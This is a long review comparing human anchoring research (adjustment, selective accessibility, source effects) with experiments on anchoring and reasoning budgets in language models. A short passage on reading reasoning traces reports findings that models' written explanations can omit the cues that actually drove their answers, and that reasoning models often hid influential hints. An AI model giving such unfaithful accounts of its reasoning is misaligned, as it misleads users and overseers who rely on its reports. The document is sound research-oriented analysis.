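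The students estimated general knowledge quantities, the ages of men in photographs, and the number of objects in glass containers. Langeborg and Eriksson divided each estimate by the true value, and on that scale the two anchors are 0.6 apart for every question.

| Task | Mean after low anchor | Mean after high anchor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.74 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Ages | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
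| Numbers of objects | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The anchoring effect did not differ significantly between the three groups in any task. Langeborg and Eriksson had expected a larger effect from the expert's numbers, at least on the general knowledge questions. If people give an expert's number and a randomly drawn one the same weight, they are not using the anchor as information.

Judging by other human results, the source probably does matter to people. Langeborg and Eriksson cite a study in which participants gave more weight to geography students' estimates of distances between cities than to fine arts students' estimates. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found smaller effects from anchors that were less diagnostic, meaning less informative about the answer. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect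 sizes, found reduced or null effects from random numbers. Studies with random anchors may differ from the rest in other ways, but the metastudy avoids this problem because it varied diagnosticity by design. With 144 students in three groups, Langeborg and Eriksson could have missed a modest difference.

The closest equivalent for language models is an experiment by An-Sheng Jhang, published in November 2026 in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Jhang gave each model the same numbers under two descriptions. In one, Jhang described the number as coming from an unrelated random-number generator, and the model had to say whether the quantity was higher or lower than that number. In the other, the number was described as coming from a "reliable reference source". Each model also answered every question without an anchor.

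Jhang calculated the logarithmic anchoring index separately for each description. *Source selectivity* is the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random generator. Suppose the true value is 120, so the anchors are 180 (120 times 1.5) and 80 (120 divided by 1.5). If a model answers 125 and 115 when the anchors come from the random generator, its index is 0.10. If it answers 170 and 90 when they come from the reliable source, its index is 0.78, so its source selectivity is 0.68. A model that follows any number in its prompt would have two high indices and a selectivity near zero.

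The effect of random anchors varied by model. The average effects were small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both set to medium reasoning effort. The average index was also small for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.039, but it was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model run with its reasoning mode off.

On the information reading, an index of 0.95 would mean that Qwen3-8B treated a random-number generator as about four times as precise as its own knowledge, measured by standard deviation, which is not a sensible use of evidence. The model may not have connected the word "random" with the number, or it may have nearly copied whatever number it had just compared with the quantity.

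The effect of response format is also hard to explain if models treat the anchor as information. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights instead of a single answer, Qwen3-8B's average index fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The new format changed neither the hint nor what the models knew about the quantity, so a model that simply updated on the hint should have given roughly the same answer in both formats.

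The small effects on the stronger models fit the information reading, because a random number should be given no weight. But a model that knows the answer will have an index near zero for both descriptions, so its source selectivity will also be near zero, even if it would distinguish between sources on a question it could not answer. GPT-6.1 Sol failed Jhang's pilot screen for known answers, so its small index is weak evidence of how it treats random numbers.

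Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed this screen, which makes their results more useful. The preregistered test found no significant effect of random anchors in either model. This does not show that the effect is zero. The pilot also used only ten questions, so the models may have known the answers to many of the 50 in the main experiment.

### Certain models resist anchors

If models use anchors as hints, uncertain models should move further towards them than certain ones. Owusu and Feldman found this pattern in six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (two base, two instruction-tuned and two distilled), using 50 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset. For one question, they told the models that a slot machine had stopped on 64, or on 79, and then asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. They calculated the probability that each model gave to nine fixed options between 64 and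 79, rather than having the models write an answer.

They defined *certainty* as the highest probability the model gave to any option when the prompt had no anchor. They measured the anchor's influence by the *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that the anchor moved from some options to others.

When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the total variation distance was about 0.04 lower, or 0.05 lower in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and questions. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for certainty, the accuracy of a model's unanchored answer made no significant difference (p = 0.48). The main results held when they expanded the set to 99 questions.

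Certainty had almost no relationship with resistance to anchoring when the two base models were pooled, but the relationship was clearly stronger in the instruction-tuned and distilled models. Within each base model, questions with higher certainty still tended to show less anchoring, though only weakly for Qwen. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models express confidence on different scales, which would hide the relationship when their results are combined. Putting a model's measured certainty into the updating formula raises the same problem, so comparisons within one model are safer than comparisons between models.

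These results match the formula well, since the true value plays no part in it. But almost any influence on a model's probabilities would give the same pattern. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of one answer. If the model was evenly split between that answer and another, the probability of the first answer rises by 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%. If the model was 95% sure of the other answer, it rises by only about 9 points, from 5% to about 14%.

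The push toward the anchor could come from Bayes' rule, which triples the odds of an answer when the hint is three times as likely if that answer is true as if it is false. Numeric priming could also triple the odds, by making numbers near the anchor easier to produce, and the resulting probabilities would be identical.

The other human accounts also predict that anchors have less effect on people who are certain. Under the adjustment account, people who are certain have a narrow range of plausible values, so even if they stop adjusting at its edge, they end up close to their unanchored estimate. Under the selective accessibility account, people with a firm answer have less need to build an estimate from whatever knowledge comes to mind. Under the scale distortion account, people who remember the figure do not have to translate an impression into a number.

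Human experiments show that uncertainty predicts how far an anchor will move an estimate, but uncertainty alone cannot identify the mechanism. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments (3,552 adults in total) that used larger quantities to widen the range of values people found plausible. Anchoring effects grew, but comparisons of relevant and irrelevant anchors showed that the added uncertainty did not cause anchoring by itself. The researchers concluded that uncertainty amplifies a bias that is already present.

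High anchors still had a stronger influence than low ones after Owusu and Feldman controlled for certainty and accuracy. The simple formula predicts equal shifts for anchors that are equally reliable and equally far from the belief. But a subject who thinks in ratios would show some asymmetry. With a belief of 100, a weight of 0.2 and anchors of 200 and 50, updating on a logarithmic scale gives about 115 and 87, a rise of 15 and a fall of 13, so the asymmetry is not strong evidence against updating.

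Some of the asymmetry may not be due to anchoring, because the total variation distance counts shifts away from the anchor as well as shifts toward it. In the instruction-tuned models, only 50% to 64% of the shifts after low anchors went toward the anchor, compared with 78% to 86% after high ones. Theories that predict a pull toward the anchor therefore do not explain the low-anchor shifts well.

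The source of the anchors is a better argument against the information reading than anything about certainty. A slot machine's number carries no information about Gandhi, yet in the base models at least 92% of the shifts went toward it. Base models may give the number some weight because they have learned to expect neighbouring sentences to be related, but that weight would reflect their training text rather than the prompt's description of the source.

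### Results that would settle the question

A decisive experiment needs questions on which the model's unanchored answers vary widely, so that a hint has room to work. It also needs a check that the model has understood where the number came from, for example by asking it afterwards whether the number could help. Jhang's comparison of sources would then separate the possibilities:

| Effect of random anchors | Effect of the same anchors from a reliable source | Conclusion |
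|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Large | Supports the information reading |
| Large | Equally large | Rules it out for that model and procedure |
| Smaller, but clearly above zero | Large | The model uses the source, but something else also moves its answers |
| Near zero | Near zero | No conclusion, because the model may know the answers or distrust both sources |

Even the first result would not be conclusive, because a model might attend more to a number from a reliable source and then anchor on it by some other process. A more demanding test would give the source's accuracy in the prompt. If the model's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 20 and the source's typical error is given as 10, 20 or 40, the formula predicts indices of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Answers that followed that sequence on new questions would be strong evidence for updating, since none of the four human accounts predicts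 those values. If the index stayed the same however accurate the source was, the model would not be weighing the anchor as evidence.

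## Adjustment that stops too early

According to the adjustment account, people start at the anchor and move away from it in steps until they settle on an estimate. If something cuts this process short, their estimate should stay closer to the anchor. Psychologists have tested this prediction with deadlines, payments and alcohol. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to vary how much reasoning it writes before it answers.

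### The test-and-adjust loop

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes adjustment as a loop. A person first tests whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it is not, they add or subtract some amount and test the new value. They repeat this until a value seems plausible, and give that value as their estimate.

Suppose someone thinks the tallest redwood could be anywhere between 200 and 400 feet. They start at an anchor of 1,000 feet and move down 100 feet every half second. After three seconds they reach 400 feet and stop, at the top of their range, although its middle is 300. A deadline of two seconds would stop them at 600 feet. A deadline of ten seconds would make no difference, because they would already have stopped.

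In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich traced insufficient adjustment to when people stop adjusting. Many values seem plausible to someone who is unsure, and people accept the first one they reach.

People may also make small adjustments because larger ones feel extreme, regardless of the effort involved. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants. In one study, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the largest adjustment allowed was 6 than when it was 15. Moving 6 units should take the same effort in both cases, but it feels more extreme when 6 is the limit.

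### Self-generated anchors and the direction of adjustment

The best early evidence for adjustment came from questions that bring a starting value to mind. One of Epley and Gilovich's questions asks when George Washington was elected president. An American who does not remember might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, knowing that the election came later. Participants in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* explained how they had reached their answers, and mentioned adjusting only when they had supplied the anchor themselves.

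Experiments on effort seemed to support the same division. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reviews findings that time pressure, mental load and alcohol all reduced people's adjustments. Paying people for accuracy increased their adjustments from self-generated anchors, but usually made no difference when the experimenter provided the anchor. Some psychologists concluded that provided anchors must work through another mechanism, such as selective accessibility.

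Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson challenged this conclusion in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010). They found that payment increased adjustment from both kinds of anchor, provided people knew which way to adjust. If they do not know, some will move up and others down, and the extra movement can cancel out in the group's average, hiding the effect of payment. Simmons and colleagues therefore think that the two kinds of anchor differ less than they had seemed to, and that adjustment and selective accessibility are complementary.

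Röseler and colleagues report failed attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's findings on mental load and on how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

### Adjustment as a trade-off between time and error

Lieder and colleagues propose that stopping early can be a sensible use of limited time. In their model, a person repeatedly makes a random change to their current estimate and compares the plausibility of the new value with that of the old one. They then keep or reject the change partly at random, favouring changes that make the estimate more plausible. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which statisticians use to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. It allows some steps in the wrong direction, so people don't need to know which way to adjust.

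The stopping rule is different too. In the test-and-adjust loop, a person stops on reaching a plausible value. In Lieder and colleagues' model, the number of steps is set in advance to minimise the total expected loss from time spent and error.

A simplified example shows how this leaves a bias. Suppose an estimate starts 60 units from the truth and each step removes a third of the remaining error. Each unit of error adds 1 point to a penalty, and each step adds 10. The total penalty is 60 points with no steps, 50 with one, about 46.7 with two and about 47.8 with three. It is therefore best to stop after two steps, with about 27 units of error left. If each step adds only 5 points, it is best to stop after four, with about 12 units left.

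Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested the idea in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018) by asking people to predict when a passenger would board a bus. Participants saw the timetable and examples of past departures. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Six of the 30 participants misunderstood the task, so the analysis covers 24.

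The researchers inferred the anchor from the pattern of errors rather than providing one. The errors suggested that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41.3% of the way to the correct answer. For a true delay of 27.5 minutes, this gives a prediction of about 15.8 minutes.

| | No penalty for error | Penalty for error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Penalty for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

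The percentages show how far people moved from the inferred anchor towards the correct answer. People moved less when time was penalised heavily and more when errors were, as the model predicts. But people who had combined the typical delay with what they knew about the current trip would have produced similar errors without starting at any anchor. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, and they ran a second experiment with provided anchors, in which the two penalties had the same effects. Röseler and colleagues still doubt that the effect counts as anchoring, because the task is so unlike the usual ones.

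### Deadlines and eye movements

Röseler and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. All the anchors were provided.

| Task | People | Time limit | Anchoring effect | Effect of less time on anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River lengths | 180 | 120 seconds for the whole set, or none | Yes | None found |
| City distances, marked on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | Reversed | None found |
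| Number of letters, chosen from two options | 60 | 1 second each, or none | None found | None found |
| Questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman | 368 | 7 seconds each, or none | Yes | None found |

The combined correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the idea of steady adjustment in one direction, and suggest instead that people adjust back and forth.

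Only two of the four studies found a normal anchoring effect, so only those two could show whether a deadline makes it stronger. In one, the river study, participants were told whether the true length was above or below the anchor, so uncertainty about direction cannot explain its result. In the other, which used Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, the deadline reduced the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds without significantly changing anchoring.

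Neither deadline would have interrupted an adjustment that takes only a second or two. Most people under pressure in the river study answered between 12 and 17 questions in two minutes, which is at least seven seconds each. The 7-second study also excluded 52 people who missed the limit, and they may have been the ones still adjusting. Röseler and colleagues consider very fast adjustment unlikely, because people can report their steps when asked. The one-second limit in the letter study should have interrupted even an adjustment this fast, but that study found no anchoring. The results count against adjustment that takes many seconds much more than against adjustment that ends quickly.

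Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, looked for signs of both processes in people's eyes. They reasoned that adjustment takes effort, which widens the pupils and reduces blinking. They expected selective accessibility to make people search for evidence that fits the anchor, so their eyes would move more often and farther, and they would spend less time on each piece of information.

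In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, 97 people made estimates with or without an anchor. When estimating product prices, those with an anchor blinked less and had slightly larger pupils, although the pupil difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.086). In the price task and a task about visible quantities, they also moved their eyes more and spent less time looking at the relevant information. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence for both processes. However, the anchor group answered a comparative question before estimating, and may have looked for less time because they had already seen the information.

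The second experiment avoids this problem by giving 31 people the same questions with anchors at different distances. With more distant anchors, people took longer, felt less confident, blinked less and had larger pupils. These results fit a process in which people take more steps from a distant anchor, but they might also occur because an implausible number surprises people or makes them doubt their own knowledge. Yu and colleagues also found that estimates were further from more distant anchors. This is weaker evidence, because it would happen even if people ignored the anchors.

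### What adjustment would look like in a model

A language model could adjust away from an anchor by writing successive estimates in its reasoning tokens, or internally, from one layer of the network to the next. The number of layers is fixed, so an experimenter cannot add more for a difficult question, but the number of reasoning tokens is easier to vary. Unless training has rewarded short answers, however, a model may face no penalty for using extra tokens, so it cannot be assumed to stop adjusting to save effort, as people are thought to do.

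The experimenter first needs the range of answers the model gives without an anchor. If the model adjusts from the anchor, its first estimate should be at or near the anchor, later estimates should move steadily away, and the last should fall on the side of that range nearest the anchor. A final answer close to the anchor doesn't by itself show adjustment, because the other accounts predict that too.

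The stopping rule also makes an unusual prediction about anchor distance. Using the same range of 200 to 400 feet, with a middle value of 300, the table compares stopping at the edge of the range with a weighted average that gives the anchor a weight of 0.2.

| Anchor, in feet | Answer if the model stops at the first plausible value | Answer from a weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 350 | 310 |
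| 600 | 400 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 440 |

If an anchor is inside the range of plausible values, the model should give the anchor as its answer. Once the anchor is outside that range, moving it further away should not change the answer. Human results roughly fit this prediction. Lieder and colleagues cite an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which raising an unrealistic anchor added less bias than raising a realistic one by the same amount. An experimenter could test this prediction in a model without reading its reasoning.

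Self-generated anchors would make another useful test, since the prompt would contain no number to copy. The classic questions are unsuitable because a capable model can probably give the boiling point of water on Everest without starting from 100°C. The test would need questions where the model can give a nearby value correctly but has to estimate the answer, such as a little-known factory's output just after the last year with widely published figures. A separate run could confirm that the model gives the nearby value correctly.

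If the model then writes that value at the start of its reasoning, the experimenter can replace it with a higher or lower one and let the model continue. An adjusting model should start from the new value and stop at the corresponding edge of its range. The experimenter would also need to show that the model is not just copying the replacement, which is now in the text. An answer at the edge of the range, some way from the replacement, would be better evidence of adjustment than one that matches it.

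### Kraishan's experiment with reasoning budgets

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces bias. The experiment used 30 decision scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and a version designed to produce the bias. Seven models from four families chose answers on scales of 7 or 11 options, in 12,350 calls in total.

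The bias score is the shift in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. It is positive if the answer moves in the direction expected of people. On an 11-option scale, a shift from option 5 to option 6 gives a score of 0.1.

Kraishan set ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but also recorded how many tokens each model actually used. The two figures were very different. The table shows the average number of tokens each model used per call:

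| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within its limits but used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. The service that relayed requests to GPT-5.1 converted each of the three positive limits into a general effort level, and all three produced about the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a limit of zero, so Kraishan left those runs out of the analysis. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what thousands of extra tokens would do.

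Kraishan measured how much each model reasoned by the number of tokens it actually used. The bias did not reliably shrink in any model as token use rose. For each doubling of tokens, the size of the bias changed by +0.003 in Claude Haiku 4.5, +0.008 in GPT-5.1, +0.003 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.066 in Qwen3. Only the increase in GPT-5.1 was statistically significant, and it mostly reflects the difference between some reasoning and none.

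These slopes combine all six biases regardless of direction, so they are a poor guide to anchoring. Four of the other five biases ran opposite to the human direction in every model. If extra reasoning weakened anchoring but strengthened one of these reversed effects, the combined slope could stay flat. Kraishan reports no separate slope for anchoring, only that none of the six biases had a significant slope of its own after correction for multiple tests. With only five anchoring questions, that test could easily miss a real decline.

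The evidence that anchoring occurred at all is better. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases to run in the human direction in every model, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. The very large standardised effect (d = 1.89) is the average score divided by its spread over 85 combinations of model, ceiling and question. Because these combinations reuse the same five questions, the effect size mainly reflects how consistently the models responded to those questions. It is not comparable with a d calculated from differences between people.

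Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average, and the change was not quite significant (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, it depends on what the model writes, not just how much.

### Why other studies found less anchoring in reasoning models

Huang and colleagues found in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that reasoning models were anchored least often, which seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding. But the reasoning models also differed from the others in size and training.

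Huang and colleagues tested short reasoning in two ordinary models. They prompted each model to consider how it would judge the question without a reference value, set its own criteria in up to 128 tokens, and then answer again. This cut the share of anchored comparative items for Llama-3.1-8B from 38.3% to 19.0%. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of anchored items with bare anchors rose from 35% to 50%.

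The reduction on comparative items may have come from the instruction to disregard the anchor, since a simple request to think carefully did not help. With that request, Llama's share of anchored comparative items stayed at 38.3% and Qwen's rose from 43.3% to 46.7%.

Takenami and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary models as buyers in simulated price negotiations. In the first condition, the seller had no special instructions. In the second, the seller had to open with a price above its target. The third was the same as the second, except that the buyer also received a warning about this tactic. In each condition, the models bargained twice over each of 161 products from an online marketplace.

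The researchers scored each deal by the buyer's *utility*, which is 1 at the buyer's target price, 0 at the highest acceptable price and negative above that. The fall in utility shows how much the high opening price cost the buyer:

| Buyer | Fall with a high opening price | Fall with a high opening price and a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
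| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that long reasoning reduces anchoring. QwQ was less affected than Qwen2.5, the model it is based on, both with and without a warning. But o1 was less affected than GPT-4o only when warned, so the reasoning models did not always have an advantage.

A negotiation also tests more than how a model makes an estimate. In one example, the seller of an apartment opened at $2,850. GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept pressing for its target of $1,530 and settled at $1,950. o1 may have anchored less on the opening price, or it may just have bargained more persistently. The successive offers come from two parties making concessions rather than one model revising its estimate, even though they resemble steps away from an anchor.

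These differences could explain the conflicting results. Training might make reasoning models less anchored, or better at bargaining, even if extra tokens have no effect on any one of them. But Kraishan also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, or with the same model when reasoning was turned off. The reasoning models were slightly more biased, by 0.031 on average, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). That comparison again combined all six biases, so it does not rule out an advantage on anchoring alone.

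### Reading adjustment from a reasoning trace

A reasoning model might write that 1,000 feet is too tall for a redwood, that 700 still seems too tall, and that 400 is reasonable. This would look like adjustment, but the model may have reached 400 in some other way and then written plausible steps leading to it. Kraishan cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's explanation can justify an answer without mentioning the cue that produced it. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had influenced them.

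A model that writes no intermediate estimates may still adjust inside its layers, so the lack of written estimates does not rule out adjustment. Human reports can also mislead. People who describe adjusting from 1776 may be giving a sensible explanation for an answer they reached another way.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to check how often DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor. Mentions were more common on questions where DeepSeek-R1 was anchored. Huang and colleagues suggest that other information dilutes the anchor's influence as the model reasons. However, a difficult question could make DeepSeek-R1 both more susceptible to the anchor and more likely to discuss it. The count also combines reasoning that starts from the anchor with reasoning that mentions it to reject it.

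Experimenters can learn more from a trace if they intervene in it. The model computes each new token from the text so far, so what it has already written can affect its answer. An experimenter could interrupt the reasoning at several points and ask for an immediate answer each time. If the model is adjusting in its reasoning tokens, the earliest answers should be closest to the anchor. If they are no closer than the later ones, the written steps probably don't move the estimate.

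### What a flat dose–response result rules out

Kraishan's result is evidence against a simple version of the adjustment account in which every extra block of reasoning moves the estimate further from the anchor. The evidence is limited to these models and the amounts of reasoning they used, and it bears only weakly on anchoring in particular.

This result does not rule out a model that stops adjusting at the first plausible value. Such a model would gain nothing from a higher token ceiling, just as a person who settles on 400 feet in three seconds would gain nothing from having ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens under a ceiling of 8,192, so it was stopping well before the limit. The adjustment account predicts a change only when a limit interrupts the process, and the larger ceilings rarely did so.

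The result does not test Lieder and colleagues' version either. Their model predicts more steps when errors are penalised more heavily or time less heavily, but raising a ceiling changes neither penalty. A closer test would give a language model a score that falls with each token and each unit of error, and vary the two penalties separately. The experimenter would have to check that the penalties changed how much the language model reasoned, since they might have no effect.

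The comparison between no reasoning and some reasoning is more informative. If a model adjusts only in its reasoning tokens, switching them off should leave its answer at or near the anchor. But ordinary models that answer with a single number usually end up some distance from it. GPT-4o, for example, had an average index of 0.34 on the SynAnchors comparative items, although it was instructed to give only a number. If GPT-4o started at the anchor and adjusted, it must have made most of the adjustment before it wrote the first digit.

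## Knowledge made accessible by the comparison

The adjustment account implies that people will repeat an anchor they find plausible, but their estimates usually move only part of the way toward it. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed the selective accessibility account to explain such cases.

### From the comparison to the estimate

In this account, people first test whether the target could equal the anchor, which brings to mind knowledge that fits that possibility. They then base their estimate on that knowledge. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles might picture it running from the north of the United States to the south. If the anchor were 200 miles, they might picture only the state of Louisiana.

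Some comparisons don't need this kind of test. Someone who knows the river's length can compare it directly with the anchor, and someone who sees an anchor of 25,000 miles can reject it because no river is that long. Strack and Mussweiler accepted that people might adjust from such implausible anchors, so they did not claim that selective accessibility explains every anchoring effect.

They also require the knowledge to be *applicable*, meaning that it bears on the quantity in question, and *representative*, meaning that it describes the target. What someone has just recalled about a gate's height is less applicable to its width. Thoughts about Antarctica are not representative of Hawaii, and people may use them as a standard of comparison instead. Hawaii then seems warmer, so the estimate moves away from the anchor. Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*.

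### Changing the dimension or the target

Strack and Mussweiler tested each condition on 32 students. In the first experiment, students said whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a given height, either 150 or 25 metres. Some then estimated its height and others its width. Other versions asked about the width first or used Cologne Cathedral.

In the second experiment, students compared the mean winter temperature in Antarctica with −20°C or −50°C, then estimated the temperature in either Antarctica or Hawaii. Another pair of questions used the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. The table gives the average estimates in standard deviations above or below the average for each question.

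| Absolute estimate | After high anchor | After low anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dimension | 1.20 | −0.55 | 1.75 |
| Different dimension | −0.20 | −0.44 | 0.24 |
| Same target | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.44 |
| Different target | −0.34 | 0.34 | −0.68 |

Anchoring was much weaker when the dimension changed, and it reversed when the target changed. Numeric priming predicts neither result, because the number 150 is the same whether the next question is about height or width. But each average comes from only eight people, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain.

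The weaker effect on a different dimension could also arise because people who take the anchor as a hint about the gate's height have little reason to use it for the width. The reversal is harder to explain this way. However, the selective accessibility account allows for a pull toward the anchor, no effect, or a push away from it, depending on how applicable and representative the knowledge is. A reversal therefore supports the account only if the researcher has predicted it, as Strack and Mussweiler did from earlier research on priming.

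A third experiment measured the response times of 67 participants. They took longer to compare a target with a plausible anchor than with an implausible one, but were then quicker to estimate the target. If the published figures are natural logarithms of milliseconds, the comparison typically took about 7.2 seconds with a plausible anchor and 6.5 with an implausible one, and the estimate took about 4.4 and 6.6 seconds respectively. Strack and Mussweiler concluded that a plausible anchor makes people think about the target, which speeds up their later estimate. But the times would be the same if people instead worked out a rough estimate to answer the comparative question and then reported it.

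Response times have no close equivalent in an ordinary language model, which does about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. The changes of dimension and target are easy to reproduce with a model, since they only require a different second question.

### Recognising words that fit the anchor

A more direct test checks which knowledge has become accessible. *Anchoring effect*, which Mussweiler and Strack wrote with Birte Englich, describes an experiment of theirs from 2000. Participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a word. They were faster to recognise words associated with expensive cars, such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", after the high anchor, and words associated with cheaper cars, such as "VW", after the low one.

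*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes a similar study in which people compared Germany's mean annual temperature with 5°C or 20°C. Those given the low anchor were faster to recognise words such as "snow", while those given the high anchor were faster to recognise words such as "sun".

These results may not show that the comparison made specific knowledge accessible. An anchor of 40,000 marks could raise the estimate just by bringing to mind the general idea of expensive things, without any particular knowledge about German cars. Mussweiler and Strack had some evidence against this explanation. When people compared their own general knowledge with a high standard, information suggesting that they were knowledgeable became more accessible, but knowledge about someone close to them did not.

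### Thinking of reasons against the anchor

If people anchor because they think mainly of reasons why the target might be close to the anchor, considering reasons why it might be far away should reduce the effect. Considering more reasons why it might be close should add little, since people have already thought of them. Chapman and Johnson tested this in the spring of 1993 by asking 172 students how likely it was that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia within a year.

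The students first compared the probability with 30% or 70%. Some then wrote a reason that fitted the anchor, some wrote a reason against it, and some wrote none. The last column shows the difference between the mean estimates divided by the 40 points between the anchors.

| Reason | Mean after 70% | Mean after 30% | Index from means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 29.5 | 0.60 |
| Fits the anchor | 46.0 | 28.8 | 0.43 |
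| Against the anchor | 41.5 | 35.3 | 0.16 |

A reason against the anchor removed most of the effect, and a reason consistent with the anchor did not strengthen it. The overall difference between the three conditions did not reach significance, but the pattern Chapman and Johnson had predicted was significant.

They found the same pattern when students took the anchor from their social security numbers and estimated the chance that a Republican would win the 1996 presidential election. Each extra point on the anchor raised the estimate by 0.31 points with no reason, 0.27 with a reason that fitted the anchor and 0.11 with a reason against it.

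A reason against the anchor could also reduce its influence by prompting people to adjust further, or by giving them new evidence to weigh against the anchor if they treat it as a hint. Chapman and Johnson argue against the second possibility because it implies that a reason in favour should strengthen the anchor's influence, and it did not.

In another of their experiments, people who had first listed features of the target, or reasons connected with it, showed more anchoring. On the selective accessibility account, the listing gave people more knowledge to select from when they considered the anchor. If thinking about the target had only made people more certain, it should have weakened the effect.

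### When the comparison brings up nothing new

A comparison should have no effect if it brings to mind only what people would have thought of anyway. Three online experiments, each with just over 600 participants, tested this by asking about a whole category and then about a part of it.

In one experiment, people compared New York's average annual temperature with 102°F or −4°F, then estimated its average summer or winter temperature. The high anchor should bring to mind the hottest days of the year, which anyone estimating the summer temperature would think of anyway. The low anchor should bring to mind cold days, which would otherwise play little part in that estimate. The reverse should hold for the winter temperature. The figures are averages that leave out the most extreme answers.

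| Estimate | After 102°F | No anchor | After −4°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, in °F | 81.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Winter, in °F | 35.1 | 29.5 | 30.4 |

Only the low anchor significantly changed the summer estimate, and only the high anchor changed the winter one. In another experiment, participants estimated the price of a small city car after a comparison question about the average new car. An anchor of $100,000 raised the typical estimate from $17,157 to $21,354, but an anchor of $1,000 did not lower it.

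The anchor that failed was always the one closer to people's unanchored estimates, but the third experiment makes it unlikely that this closeness explains the failure. An anchor of 102°F raised the summer estimate from 82.2°F to 85.5°F when the comparison was about the summer temperature, but left it almost unchanged at 82.4°F when the comparison was about the whole year.

Numeric priming and adjustment both predict an effect from either anchor, so these results are among the best evidence for selective accessibility. Another possible explanation is that thinking about the annual temperature itself lowers people's summer estimates, cancelling out the effect of the high anchor.

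### Failed replications

In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with a published test that they considered a signature of selective accessibility, and a fifth with a different method. None of the five produced evidence for the account. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists the work in its online atlas of replications, under *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, as a failed replication of the Mussweiler and Strack article that reported the car-price experiment.

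Harris and colleagues also concluded that some earlier tests of the account have a weak theoretical basis, and advised researchers to stop using them for this purpose. If a test cannot identify selective accessibility in people, it cannot identify it in a language model that passes the test either.

*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* examines the two steps separately. After comparing a target with an anchor, people named an example from the target's category. The values of these examples were not shifted toward the anchor, but people who named examples with higher values also tended to give higher estimates. This fits the second step, in which people base their estimate on what comes to mind, but not the first, in which the anchor influences what comes to mind.

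Chapman and Johnson describe an earlier study whose result suggests the opposite. People compared the length of the river Elbe with an anchor, then wrote down their thoughts. After a high anchor, these thoughts mostly suggested that the river was long, and after a low anchor, that it was short.

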